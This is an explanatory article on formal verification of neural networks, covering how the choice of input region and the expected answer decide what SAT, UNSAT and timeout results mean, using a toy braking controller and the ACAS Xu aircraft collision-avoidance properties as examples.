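# Verifying neural networks on chosen input regions: how the region decides what the result means

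## What a verifier is asked and what it answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. The usual alternative is testing, in which an engineer runs the network on many inputs and checks each output, but testing can always miss a fault on an input that wasn't tried. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every allowed input or returns an input that breaks it. Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools and on problems from areas including aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and image classification.

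The set of allowed inputs is called the input region, and the condition on the outputs is called the property. Somebody has to choose the region, and a proof covers only that region. People usually pick a single situation, such as an intruder aircraft straight ahead, and describe it by a lower and an upper bound on each input, which makes the region a box.

### From a property to a search

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In most verification work that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which the last layer normally leaves out. A unit with positive z is active and outputs z unchanged, while a unit with negative z is inactive and outputs zero. Verification is hard because units can switch between these two states.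 As long as none of them does, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse.

A verifier checks whether a property Q holds for the network's output N(x) at every input x in a region X. A box-shaped region contains too many points to test one by one, so the verifier runs a query, which is a search for an x in X at which Q(N(x)) is false. Any such x is a counterexample, and if the verifier proves that none exists, Q holds on all of X.

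Users often have to negate the property by hand because VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries, supported only searches, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. For a classifier, the negation of "class 3 gets the highest score" is "class 1 scores at least as high as class 3, or class 2 does, or class 4 does", and so on for every other class. Until recently the format also lacked a precise definition of what a file meant. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out to provide one in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, with a formal syntax and semantics.

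### SAT and UNSAT

Verifiers take their vocabulary from logic solvers. A query is satisfiable, or SAT, if some input meets it, and unsatisfiable, or UNSAT, if none does. The query is normally the negation of the property, so SAT usually means that the property fails, which can confuse readers who take "satisfied" to mean that the requirement is satisfied. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the common convention, in which SAT comes with a counterexample and UNSAT means that the desired property is valid.

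Usage in the literature is looser. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines SAT to mean that some input produces an output satisfying "the property", but does not specify whether the property is wanted or unwanted. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) says that SAT denotes a violation of the safety property and that this case "is referred to as safe", which looks like a mistake.

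For some queries, SAT also doesn't indicate a failure. In *Reluplex*, an early and influential verifier for ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) work through a toy network with one input x. Its two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, so the network returns the absolute value of x. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the example, which means only that such an output is possible.

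For any query, SAT means that some input satisfies it, and UNSAT means that none does. From here on, a query is a search for violations unless stated otherwise, so SAT means that the property fails somewhere in the region and UNSAT means that it holds throughout. When a query instead tests whether a desired behaviour is possible, SAT shows that at least one input produces it but not whether any others do. UNSAT then means that the behaviour never occurs in the region, which may be a cause for concern.

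### Bounding, fixing and splitting

A verifier begins by computing bounds on each unit's value before its ReLU. In the first layer, this value is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its minimum and maximum over a box follow by simple arithmetic. The verifier carries these bounds forward layer by layer. If both bounds lie on the same side of zero, the unit is active or inactive across the whole region, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with a linear function, the identity if the unit is active and zero if it is inactive. If the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, the unit is called unstable.

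The toy network shows both cases. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit is active throughout and the second is inactive, so the network is y = x. For x between −1 and 1, both units are unstable. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2. The proof fails even though the true maximum is 1, because adding the ranges ignores that one unit is zero whenever the other is positive.

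The verifier fixes this by splitting the region into two cases, one where the first unit is active (x is at least 0) and one where it is inactive. In each case, the other unit's state is also determined, and the bound drops to 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the answer is UNSAT.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard method, linear relaxation. For an unstable unit with range l to u, the verifier replaces the ReLU curve with the area between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 that the tool can tune. In the toy network, the upper lines are x/2 + 1/2 and −x/2 + 1/2. Their sum is 1, which proves the property without a split. In a network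 with hundreds of units, the bounds are nearly always somewhat loose, and the verifier still has to split.

Branch and bound repeats these steps. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, the verifier starts with a queue that holds only the original problem. It takes a problem from the queue and computes a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If the bound is positive, that problem is finished. If not, the verifier picks an unstable unit and adds two smaller problems to the queue, one for each state of the unit. If the queue empties, the property holds. Many tools first run the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property, because a single counterexample ends the search.

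A verifier can split the input region instead of the units, for example by halving the range of one input. Some researchers use the same splitting to measure how much of a region is safe. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, so in one of its parallel modes, *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) splits inputs by default only for networks with ten inputs or fewer.

With n unstable units there are 2ⁿ combinations of states, but verifiers rarely check more than a small fraction of them. Katz and colleagues tested aircraft networks with 300 ReLU units each. Across the properties they decided, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, and splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the rest. The choice of which unit to split also matters a good deal. Davis and colleagues solved up to 57% more problems by simulating several splits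 before choosing one.

### Why a smaller region usually runs faster

Shrinking the region narrows the range of every unit, so fewer ranges straddle zero and fewer units need a split. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on one aircraft network. They chose a point, let each of the five inputs move away from it by at most a fixed radius, and checked whether the network's preferred advice stayed the same throughout that box. Three of their five points gave these results:

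| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 s | UNSAT, 863 s | UNSAT, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 s | UNSAT, 436 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 99 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 53 s | UNSAT, 221 s |
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 1 s | UNSAT, 6 s |

At point 5 the time fell from about four hours to six seconds. Point 1 is an exception. The verifier found counterexamples fairly quickly in the larger boxes there, but took longest to prove that there were none at radius 0.025, the largest radius tested at which the property holds.

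One of the competition's benchmarks supports the explanation that unstable units make verification harder. Its designers take a problem from an earlier year and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. According to Ladner and colleagues, this makes the property harder to verify, even though the region is the same.

### How hard the problem is in general

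Deciding whether a query is SAT is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities define both the region and the output condition. Katz and colleagues stated this in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

Their repair also shows that the hard part is finding the right state for every ReLU unit. Once those states are known, the problem reduces to a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. For the other half of the proof, they translate any formula of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network and a query, so a fast method for all queries would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. The verification problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

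A polynomial-time method for every query therefore exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question. The theorem is about the worst case and does not determine how long a given query must take. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. The choice of region affects this number, because units that stay active or stay inactive throughout the region no longer count. If k units remain unstable, the query can be decided with at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however many units the network has.

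### No answer, and wrong answers

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines the two properties that people want from a verifier. A sound verifier produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. A complete verifier produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time.

A finite run can still take too long, so in practice every run has a time limit and a third possible outcome, the timeout. One entry in Ladner and colleagues concerns six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per query and left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries on these classifiers undecided.

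Incomplete tools stop earlier by design. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property from bounds without any splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither works. It settled 92 of the 186 standard aircraft queries. Three complete tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each, including queries on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. A timeout or an "unknown" therefore reflects the tool, the time limit and the size of the region, and is not evidence for or against the property.

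A SAT answer is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the returned input. But earlier editions of the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly in the region.

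An UNSAT answer cannot be checked in a comparable way unless the tool also writes out a proof, which Marabou can do for some of its features. Otherwise the user has to trust the software. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, and Agate, an unfinished tool with a late bug in its counterexample output, had 955. Rounding errors can also make an answer wrong. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

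### Why not check every input?

A user can set each input's bounds to its full range, but the right output differs between situations. An aircraft network should report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, but not when the intruder is close and on a collision course. A good network would therefore satisfy neither "always clear" nor "never clear" over all inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network in normal operation receives inputs from only a small part of its input space, and that there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour on the rest.

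Large regions also take more computation to verify. When Reluplex timed out on one aircraft property, Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout to the large input region and the particular network. They also tried to prove that small changes to an input never alter the output much anywhere in the input space. This requires two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only on small networks.

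Some properties should hold everywhere, and people check those over the whole input space. The cersyve benchmark in Ladner and colleagues contains networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems, which roughly means they mark out states from which the system stays safe. A certificate that fails for some states is worthless, so the region is the system's entire bounded state space. The systems have between two and six state variables, and the networks have only a few thousand parameters. Three tools decided all twelve queries, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six.

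## How the region and the expected answer decide what a result tells

Verifying the same property of the same network can return UNSAT in one region and SAT in another. How informative either answer is depends on which inputs the region contains and what people had reason to expect there. A controller with a single ReLU unit can show this in a few lines of arithmetic.

A car is closing in on a slower car ahead. The controller receives the closing speed c in metres per second and the gap d in metres, and outputs a signal b = ReLU(c − 0.5d). The car brakes fully if b is at least 1 and does not brake otherwise. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 5 m/s every second, so if the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by c²/10 metres, the stopping distance, before the closing speed reaches zero. The property is b ≥ 1, and the query searches for a point (c, d) with b < 1.

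The value of c − 0.5d is smallest at the lowest speed and largest gap, so checking that one corner decides a whole box.

### Four regions checked by hand

Box A covers speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and gaps from 0 to 8 m. At its worst corner, (5, 8), b = 5 − 4 = 1, which just meets the property. The answer is UNSAT, and the car brakes everywhere in the box.

Box B covers speeds from 25 to 30 m/s and gaps from 50 to 60 m. At (25, 60), c − 0.5d is −5, so b = 0 and the answer is SAT. This is a real fault. The stopping distance is 62.5 m, so a collision is already unavoidable with a 60 m gap, but braking at once would cut the impact speed to 5 m/s. The controller doesn't brake until the gap is down to 48 m, and the car hits at about 12 m/s.

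Box C covers speeds from 2 to 5 m/s and gaps from 60 to 100 m. The answer is again SAT, and b = 0 at every point in the box. But the stopping distance is at most 2.5 m, and a collision is at least 12 seconds away. Not braking is correct here, so the property is wrong for this region. The verifier's output has the same form for B and C because the query doesn't include stopping distances, so a person has to look at the counterexample and judge whether it matters.

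For the fourth region, suppose a user wants to check Box B again but swaps the bounds on the gap, so that d must be at least 60 and at most 50. No number satisfies both, so the region is empty and the answer is UNSAT. On the same region, the verifier would also "prove" that b is always at least 1,000. This kind of UNSAT is vacuous, and the user can't tell it from the genuine one on Box A by the verdict alone.

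### Asking for braking only where the car needs it

Box C went wrong because the property demanded braking where none was needed. A better requirement is that the car brakes whenever the gap is no larger than the stopping distance, that is, whenever d ≤ c²/10. At a given speed the hardest case is d = c²/10, so the controller meets the requirement if

c − c²/20 ≥ 1, or equivalently c² − 20c + 20 ≤ 0.

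The roots are 10 ± √80, so the controller fails above 10 + √80, about 18.9 m/s. It fails because the gap at which it starts to brake, 2c − 2 metres, grows linearly with speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap at which the controller starts to brake (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 15 | 28 | 22.5 |
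| 20 | 38 | 40 |
| 25 | 48 | 62.5 |
| 30 | 58 | 90 |

The controller also fails at speeds below 10 − √80, about 1.06 m/s. The stopping distance at those speeds is at most 11 cm, and the car's designer has to decide whether a missed braking signal at walking pace or less matters.

The new region has a curved edge, which many tools handle poorly. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) note that realistic safety conditions for vehicles usually involve nonlinear arithmetic, which neither the classical verifiers nor their common file format supported. Ladner and colleagues say that the new version of that format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations. The older workaround is to cover the curved region with boxes, and whether that works depends on when a verdict for one region also holds for another.

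### What carries over to smaller and larger regions

An UNSAT answer on a region also holds on every subset of that region, because a subset contains no new points. A SAT answer also holds on every region that contains the original, because the counterexample is still there.

Neither rule works in the other direction. Box A is UNSAT, but raising its largest gap from 8 to 9 m makes it SAT, because this adds the point (5, 9), where b is 0.5. Box B is SAT, but the part of it with speeds from 29 to 30 m/s and gaps from 50 to 55 m is UNSAT, because b is at least 1.5 there.

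Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They call one query a refinement of another if both concern the same network and the first query's input region and set of unwanted outputs lie within those of the second. Anything impossible under the original query is also impossible under the refinement. In the toy example, the proof that b ≥ 1 on Box A therefore also proves that b ≥ 0.5 there. The result also applies to intermediate steps, so a verifier that has ruled out some combination of active and inactive units on a large region need not consider it again on a smaller region inside it. They built this reuse into Marabou and used it to find how far the pixels of a handwritten digit can change before the network classifies it differently. Average time per digit fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the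 number solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

The rules also imply that if a set of boxes covers a region, a proof on every box is a proof on the region. For example, the controller does what it should throughout the curved region between 16 and 18 m/s. A single box around that region must allow gaps up to 32.4 m, and the answer on that box is SAT, with a counterexample at (16, 32.4). But the stopping distance at 16 m/s is only 25.6 m, so this point lies outside the curved region and breaks no requirement. Four boxes fit more closely if each is 0.5 m/s wide and reaches up to the stopping distance at its own top speed. The lowest value of b in any of them is 1.3, so the answer is UNSAT on all four, and therefore on the curved region inside them.

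A timeout on one region doesn't determine the result for a larger or smaller one. After a timeout, Elsaleh and colleagues halve the region along its widest input and run the query on both halves, splitting again as needed. The original query is SAT if any piece is SAT, and UNSAT only if every piece is proved UNSAT.

A SAT result for a region does not carry over to its subsets, so finding a counterexample leaves most of the region undecided. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes VERAPAK, a tool that handles this by dividing the region around the counterexample. It examines the piece that contains the counterexample and puts the other pieces back in the queue. Its verdict "unsafe" can mean that one input in a piece violates the property, as in Box B, or that all of them do, as in Box C. A second query that searches for a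 point with b ≥ 1 instead of b < 1 can distinguish the two cases. It returns UNSAT on Box C, so the car never brakes there, and SAT on Box B.

### What one verdict on two boxes hides

A user might save a run by checking A and B together in the smallest box that contains both, which covers speeds from 5 to 30 m/s and gaps from 0 to 60 m. The answer is SAT. This result no longer includes the proof for A, and it may not show the fault in B either. A verifier needs only one counterexample, and it could return (5, 60), a slow car with a stopping distance of 2.5 m. A reader will reasonably call that point a false alarm and may never learn about (25, 60).

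The standard file format also lets a user specify A or B without the space between them. A counterexample must then come from B, which is an improvement, but the verdict alone is still the same whether A, B or both fail. Merging the regions can also hide a problem when the answer is UNSAT. If B were empty because its lower and upper bounds had been swapped, the combined query would still return UNSAT because A contains no counterexample, and nobody would notice that the high-speed case had not been checked.

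Separate queries cost more runs but keep these outcomes apart. They also let the user write down, for each region, which answer to expect.

### Expected and actual answers

An expectation can come from physics, simulation, earlier tests or the way somebody built the problem. Comparing it with the verdict gives four cases:

| | UNSAT | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to hold | A guarantee over the region | A fault in the network, or a property that is wrong for part of the region |
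| Expected to fail | A faulty encoding, a bug in the verifier or a wrong belief about the network | A check that the query can detect failure, with a concrete example |

Most people want verification to return UNSAT for a property they expect to hold. Katz and colleagues checked two properties requiring that the aircraft networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They expected both to hold, and got UNSAT for each property on all 42 networks they tested it on.

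**Expected to hold, but SAT.** The counterexample may show a fault that training left in the network. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) describes a network with 84 inputs that predicts vehicle motion on a highway, and a rule that limits the average of its predicted actions. Surprisingly, not all of the networks trained on the same data obeyed the rule. The problem can also lie outside the network. Prebet and colleagues found numerous counterexamples in two highway-driving networks and took them as a sign of problems in the simulator used to train the networks, which did not match the written specification for the same task. Sometimes people change their minds about the property, as Katz and colleagues did when 35 aircraft networks broke a rule about distant intruders and the behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

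**Expected to fail, and SAT.** Simulations had already suggested that one aircraft network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Katz and colleagues' verifier found an input where it did, which confirmed the problem and gave the developers a case to retrain on. An expected failure also tests the query itself. If a user of the braking controller types b < 0 instead of b < 1, the query returns UNSAT on every region, because a ReLU output is never negative. UNSAT is also the correct answer to the intended query on Box A, so the error goes unnoticed there. Anyone who has worked out the stopping distance expects SAT on Box B, so an UNSAT result there reveals the error immediately.

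Competition organisers use the same idea to test verifiers, since they usually do not know the right answers beforehand. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues starts from 100 random logic formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, and turns each into a network and a query with the same answer. The designers of an image benchmark kept about 18% of problems with known counterexamples so that they could detect a tool that tends to answer UNSAT.

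When a property is expected to fail but the verifier returns UNSAT, the first thing to suspect is a bug in the verifier. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and looked for verifiers that still claimed to have proved the properties. They trained each network to misclassify the planted input but correctly classify the other inputs that a quick search for counterexamples would try, so that the verifiers would go on to run the code that constructs proofs. This exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Every problem in the version used in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had a counterexample, so any UNSAT result there probably meant a bug.

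In an earlier competition, in 2023, one set of image classifiers lacked such problems, and no entrant could falsify any of its cases. Marabou reported proofs for 100% of them, the same score a program that printed UNSAT every time would have received. The organisers later traced Marabou's results to a fault in the way it used an external solver.

A simple calculation shows why an unexpected UNSAT deserves suspicion. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a property fails in some region, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a mistake in the query or the tool would turn a real failure into UNSAT. If the verifier returns UNSAT, either the property holds, which had a probability of 0.01, or it fails and a mistake hid the failure, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. A mistake is therefore about five times as likely as a correct result. If the engineer rechecks the query, tries a second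 verifier and still gets UNSAT, the original belief starts to look wrong.

### How much news a verdict carries

Information theory measures the surprise in an event of probability p as −log₂ p, in units called bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and an event that was certain to happen gives none. The same formula applies to verdicts if the tool and the query are correct and someone assigns a probability to the answer beforehand.

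If the engineer puts the probability of a violation at 1%, UNSAT has a probability of 99% and carries −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits, of information. SAT carries −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. The probability-weighted average for the run is 0.08 bits. This average is highest, at one bit, when the two answers are equally likely. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN returned 1,182 SAT and 1,982 UNSAT answers. For someone who knew only those proportions, a SAT would carry about 1.4 bits and an UNSAT about 0.7. Competition problems are less predictable than the engineer's partly because their designers often filter out those that a simple method can settle.

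Under the inheritance rules, once Box A is UNSAT, every smaller box inside it must also be UNSAT, so checking fifty such boxes adds zero bits of information. In the robustness tests by Katz and colleagues, for example, UNSAT at radius 0.1 around point 5 guaranteed UNSAT at the four smaller radii, so the runs at those radii showed only how long the computation took.

Binary search can find the speed at which the braking controller starts to fail. Each query covers the curved region from 10 m/s up to a different top speed. The answer at 20 m/s is SAT, so the limit is lower. At 15, 17.5 and 18.75 m/s it is UNSAT, and at 19.375 m/s it is SAT. These five queries narrow the range from 20 m/s (10 to 30) to about 0.6 m/s. If every speed in the range was equally likely to be the limit beforehand, each query gave exactly one bit, the most that a query with two possible answers can give on average.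 Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use binary search to find the largest disagreement between two networks over a region. They trained 16 controllers to balance a pole on a short platform, then measured how much the controllers disagreed on inputs from a platform about four times as long. Only five controllers performed well on the longer platform, and the three that agreed best were among them.

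The measure depends on whose expectations go into it. A regulator who puts the chance of a violation at 30% gets about 0.5 bits from the same UNSAT that gave the engineer 0.0145. The measure also assumes that the query can return SAT. The mistyped query b < 0 returns UNSAT whether or not the controller is safe, so its result carries no information about the controller. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building structured arguments that a system is safe, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, not just support the claim. Running the same query on a region where it should return SAT is an easy way to check whether it can.

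*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a related idea and measures the weight of evidence by how much it changes the probability of a claim. New evidence counts for more when it is surprising or different in kind from earlier evidence. By that standard, an UNSAT result on a braking region at motorway speeds would add more to the Box A result than an UNSAT result on another box at 5 to 10 m/s.

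Expected guarantees are still worth proving because they provide assurance, even when they reveal little new. People who certify an aircraft system hope for no surprises, and they need a justified claim about every input in a region. Katz and colleagues point out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters, which earlier certification work had used on a related system, could not justify such a claim for a network with continuous inputs.

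Small risks also add up. If an engineer checks 100 separate boxes and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Each UNSAT result carries little information, but all 100 together carry 1.45 bits and rule out a violation that was more likely than not. Bits also don't measure how serious a violation would be. A 1% chance that a car fails to brake at 25 m/s is worth eliminating even though the engineer was already nearly sure that it would brake.

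## Aircraft encounters: ten properties and their regions

The aircraft networks in the earlier examples belong to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of these networks. Each property has its own region, ranging from a last-second head-on encounter to the entire input space. Tool developers still use the ten properties as a benchmark, and later tools have resolved every query that Reluplex left open.

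### Forty-five networks in place of one table

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system developed in response to mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer design. Its developers compute the best advice for each situation beforehand, weighing the risk of a collision against needless alerts. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only turns. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers explored neural networks as a replacement. Katz and colleagues worked with an early prototype of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

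Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers rounded to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The selected network receives the other five as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the own aircraft, in radians, with 0 straight ahead and positive angles to the left
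- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's, so that 0 means the same direction and π or −π the opposite one
- v, the own aircraft's speed in feet per second
- w, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The network's advice is the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest, so verifying that "the network never advises clear of conflict" means checking that clear of conflict never has the lowest score.

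### The ten properties

The definitions below come from the appendix of the Reluplex paper. An input that a row doesn't mention can take any value in its range.

| Property | Encounter | Region | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant intruder, much slower than the own aircraft | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v ≥ 1,145; w ≤ 60 | Score of clear of conflict is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score |
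| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v ≥ 980; w ≥ 960 | Not clear of conflict |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v ≥ 1,000; w from 700 to 800 | Not clear of conflict |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | ρ from 250 to 400; θ from 0.2 to 0.4; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005; v from 100 to 400; w from 0 to 400 | Strong right |
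| 6 | Intruder "sufficiently far away" | ρ from 12,000 to 62,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005 | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Every input over its full range | No strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | θ from −π to −0.75π; ψ from −0.1 to 0.1; v and w from 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or clear of conflict |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | ρ from 2,000 to 7,000; θ from −0.4 to −0.14; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; v from 100 to 150; w from 0 to 150 | Strong left |
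| 10 | Far away intruder | ρ from 36,000 to 60,760; θ from 0.7 to π; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; v from 900 to 1,200; w from 600 to 1,200 | Clear of conflict |

Katz and colleagues expected all ten properties to hold. The next table gives Reluplex's verdicts and its total running time for the queries it settled. For the properties with one network, the brackets give the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation. The last column gives the region's share of the input space.

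| Property | Networks tested | Verdict in 2017 | Total time | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 45 | UNSAT on 41, timeout on 4 | 4.6 days | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | The 36 with a previous advisory other than clear of conflict | SAT on 35, UNSAT on 1 | 23 hours | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT on all | 7.8 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT on all | 3.5 hours | 0 |
| 5 | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
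| 6 | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) | UNSAT | 50 hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 1 (clear of conflict, 100 s) | Timeout | – | 1 |
| 8 | 1 (weak left, 100 s) | SAT | 11 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 9 | 1 (weak right, 5 s) | UNSAT | 28 hours | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 1 (strong left, 20 s) | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

### How small the regions are

The shares follow from the bounds in property 7: distances from 0 to 60,760 ft, all angles, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. A box's share of this space is the product of the fractions it covers of each range. For property 1, which leaves both angles free, that is

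(4,812 / 60,760) × (55 / 1,100) × (60 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0792 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 0.02%. Property 3 restricts all five inputs:

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Each of these factors is at least 0.4%, but their product is one part in 40 million. A tester who drew 1.5 million points uniformly at random from the input space would have less than a 4% chance of getting even one in this region, whereas a verifier covers the whole region in one query.

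Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so its region is a slice with no volume. It covers a fraction of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the encounters with ψ = 0. The proof doesn't apply to an intruder whose heading differs from 0 by a hundredth of a degree. A ReLU network is continuous, so such a small shift changes its scores only slightly, but that can be enough to change which score is lowest.

No network appears in more than five of the ten properties. The network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and 0 seconds until loss of vertical separation appears in properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, whose regions together cover less than 0.07% of its input space. But volume is a poor measure of a region's importance, because real encounters aren't spread evenly over the space and a small region can contain many of the dangerous ones.

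The verbal descriptions can also make a region sound larger than it is. Property 6 describes an intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but ψ may vary by only 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees, so the intruder must fly in almost exactly the opposite direction. If ψ were free, the region would cover 62% of the input space, over 1,200 times as much as it does now. Property 10 has a similar description and allows about 0.6 degrees. Someone who read only the descriptions might conclude that the networks never advise a turn when the intruder is distant, but neither proof establishes this.

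### Intruder straight ahead

Properties 3 and 4 have narrow regions and clear expectations, and both were proved on every network tested. The proof for property 3 has less practical value than it seems. Aircraft in its region are at most 1,800 ft apart and close at 1,940 to 2,400 ft/s, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time. If both are already at the same height, useful advice had to come much earlier. Twenty seconds before they meet, they are at least 38,800 ft apart, far outside the region.

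Property 4 leaves more time. The own aircraft closes at 200 to 500 ft/s and catches up in 3 to 9 seconds. Even in 3 seconds, a strong turn can move it about 280 ft. But both properties exclude only "clear of conflict", so a network that advised a weak turn in the wrong direction would pass.

The choice of networks matters as well as the choice of inputs. Katz and colleagues excluded from both properties the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation was 60, 80 or 100 seconds away. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" is probably the right advice even if the intruder is straight ahead.

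The VNN-COMP competition now runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 results by number without naming the properties, but the verdict counts fit the order of the ten properties. If the queries follow that order, properties 3 and 4 each hold on the same 42 networks as in 2017 and fail on the three that Katz and colleagues left out. "Proved on all 42" and "false on 3 of 45" would then describe the same behaviour, differing only in whether those three networks are counted.

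### A property that nearly every network broke

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, though they later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and these 36 are the ones whose previous advisory was a turn. The property was therefore checked over this region on networks that could not reasonably be expected to satisfy it.

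That explanation doesn't cover the other nine networks, whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". In the 2026 results, property 2 fails on five of them, those for 1 to 40 seconds until loss of vertical separation. A preference for repeating the previous advisory can't explain why that advisory gets the worst score.

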